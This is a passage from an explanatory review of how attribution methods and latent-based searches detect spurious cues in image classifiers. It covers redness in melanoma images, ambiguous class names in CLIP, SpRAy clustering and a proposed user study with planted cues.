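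To test the cue, the researchers increased the red in the images. The classifier then missed more melanomas, with accuracy on them falling from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. The latent associated with this cue had a contribution of only about 5 per cent, but the change lowered melanoma accuracy by about 20 points, so a cue with a small average contribution can still be harmful.

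They then trained a second classifier on embeddings to which they had added random amounts of the "red" direction, so that redness no longer helped to predict the label. With the same increase in red, the second classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell by only 5.1 points. This is good evidence that the first classifier depended on colour and that the latent's direction was the right one.

It is weaker evidence about the background, because the edit changed the red channel of the whole image. The lesion became redder too, and redness within a lesion can be medically meaningful. After the correction, the main red latent counted in favour of melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if it refers to the lesion itself. Reddening only the skin around the lesion would separate the effect of background redness from that of lesion redness. Location is useful for this test because the latent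 identifies the feature and a mask shows which part of the image to change.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A person who already suspects the tint can edit the image and check. Finding a cue without a suspicion is harder, because someone has to notice that something is wrong. Dreyer and colleagues automated part of the search:

1. For each class, calculate the usual contribution of every latent on images of that class.
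2. Find images of other classes that nevertheless score high for the class name.
3. Flag every latent whose contribution to such an image is more than three standard deviations above its usual value.
4. Look through the flagged images and decide by hand what they have in common.

They sorted their findings into four types and tested whether better prompts would help. The last column shows how much the AUC changes when the prompt has a fuller description and a standard template. The AUC is the chance that an image of the right class scores higher than a misleading one.

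| Type of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with a better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.005 |

About two thirds of the cases come from ambiguity in the class name. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine. If the user means the bird and the map highlights a construction crane, neither the map's location nor a deletion test would reveal the mistake, because the map does cover a crane. Better prompts helped with these cases and with text in the image, but not with spurious visual cues. When Dreyer and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings instead of using text prompts, the classifiers handled ambiguity and text in the image better, but were more easily misled by spurious cues.

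The search can miss the strongest spurious cues. If water contributes heavily to the class score in nearly every photograph of a water ouzel, a large contribution from water is normal for that class. A photograph of a lake without a water ouzel may then score high for the class because of the water, but step 3 won't flag the water because its contribution isn't unusual. The method is better suited to cues that are rare within a class.

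An older approach, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups the attribution maps of many images by similarity. If a classifier recognises most horses by their shape and some by a copyright notice in the corner, the second group of maps should form a separate cluster, which a person can then inspect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy on image classifiers to separate images with a spurious cue from those without it. They report that it worked less well when the features were complex or one group was very rare. One group is often rare in practice, because a model is most likely to rely on a cue when almost every training image of the class contains it. This also makes it hard to tell whether an attempt to correct the model has worked, because the validation set contains few counterexamples.

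Overlapping cues are also a problem for SpRAy, because it relies on differences between maps. With the red and green digits, a network that used colour and one that used shape could have nearly the same maps, so there might be no second cluster.

The user study by Bilgiç and colleagues asked people to name the class that a map belonged to, so it doesn't show whether they would notice an unexpected cue. Researchers could test this more directly by fine-tuning two copies of CLIP, one of them on images with a planted cue, and showing people maps from either copy without telling them what to look for. They would then compare how often people say that each copy uses something other than the object. People might not notice the cue, because in the test by Belsare and colleagues, one explanation method placed more heat on the relevant objects for the model with the shortcut. The researchers should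 plant a tint as well as a logo, because a logo can stand out on a map as a separate bright region, while a tint covers the whole picture.
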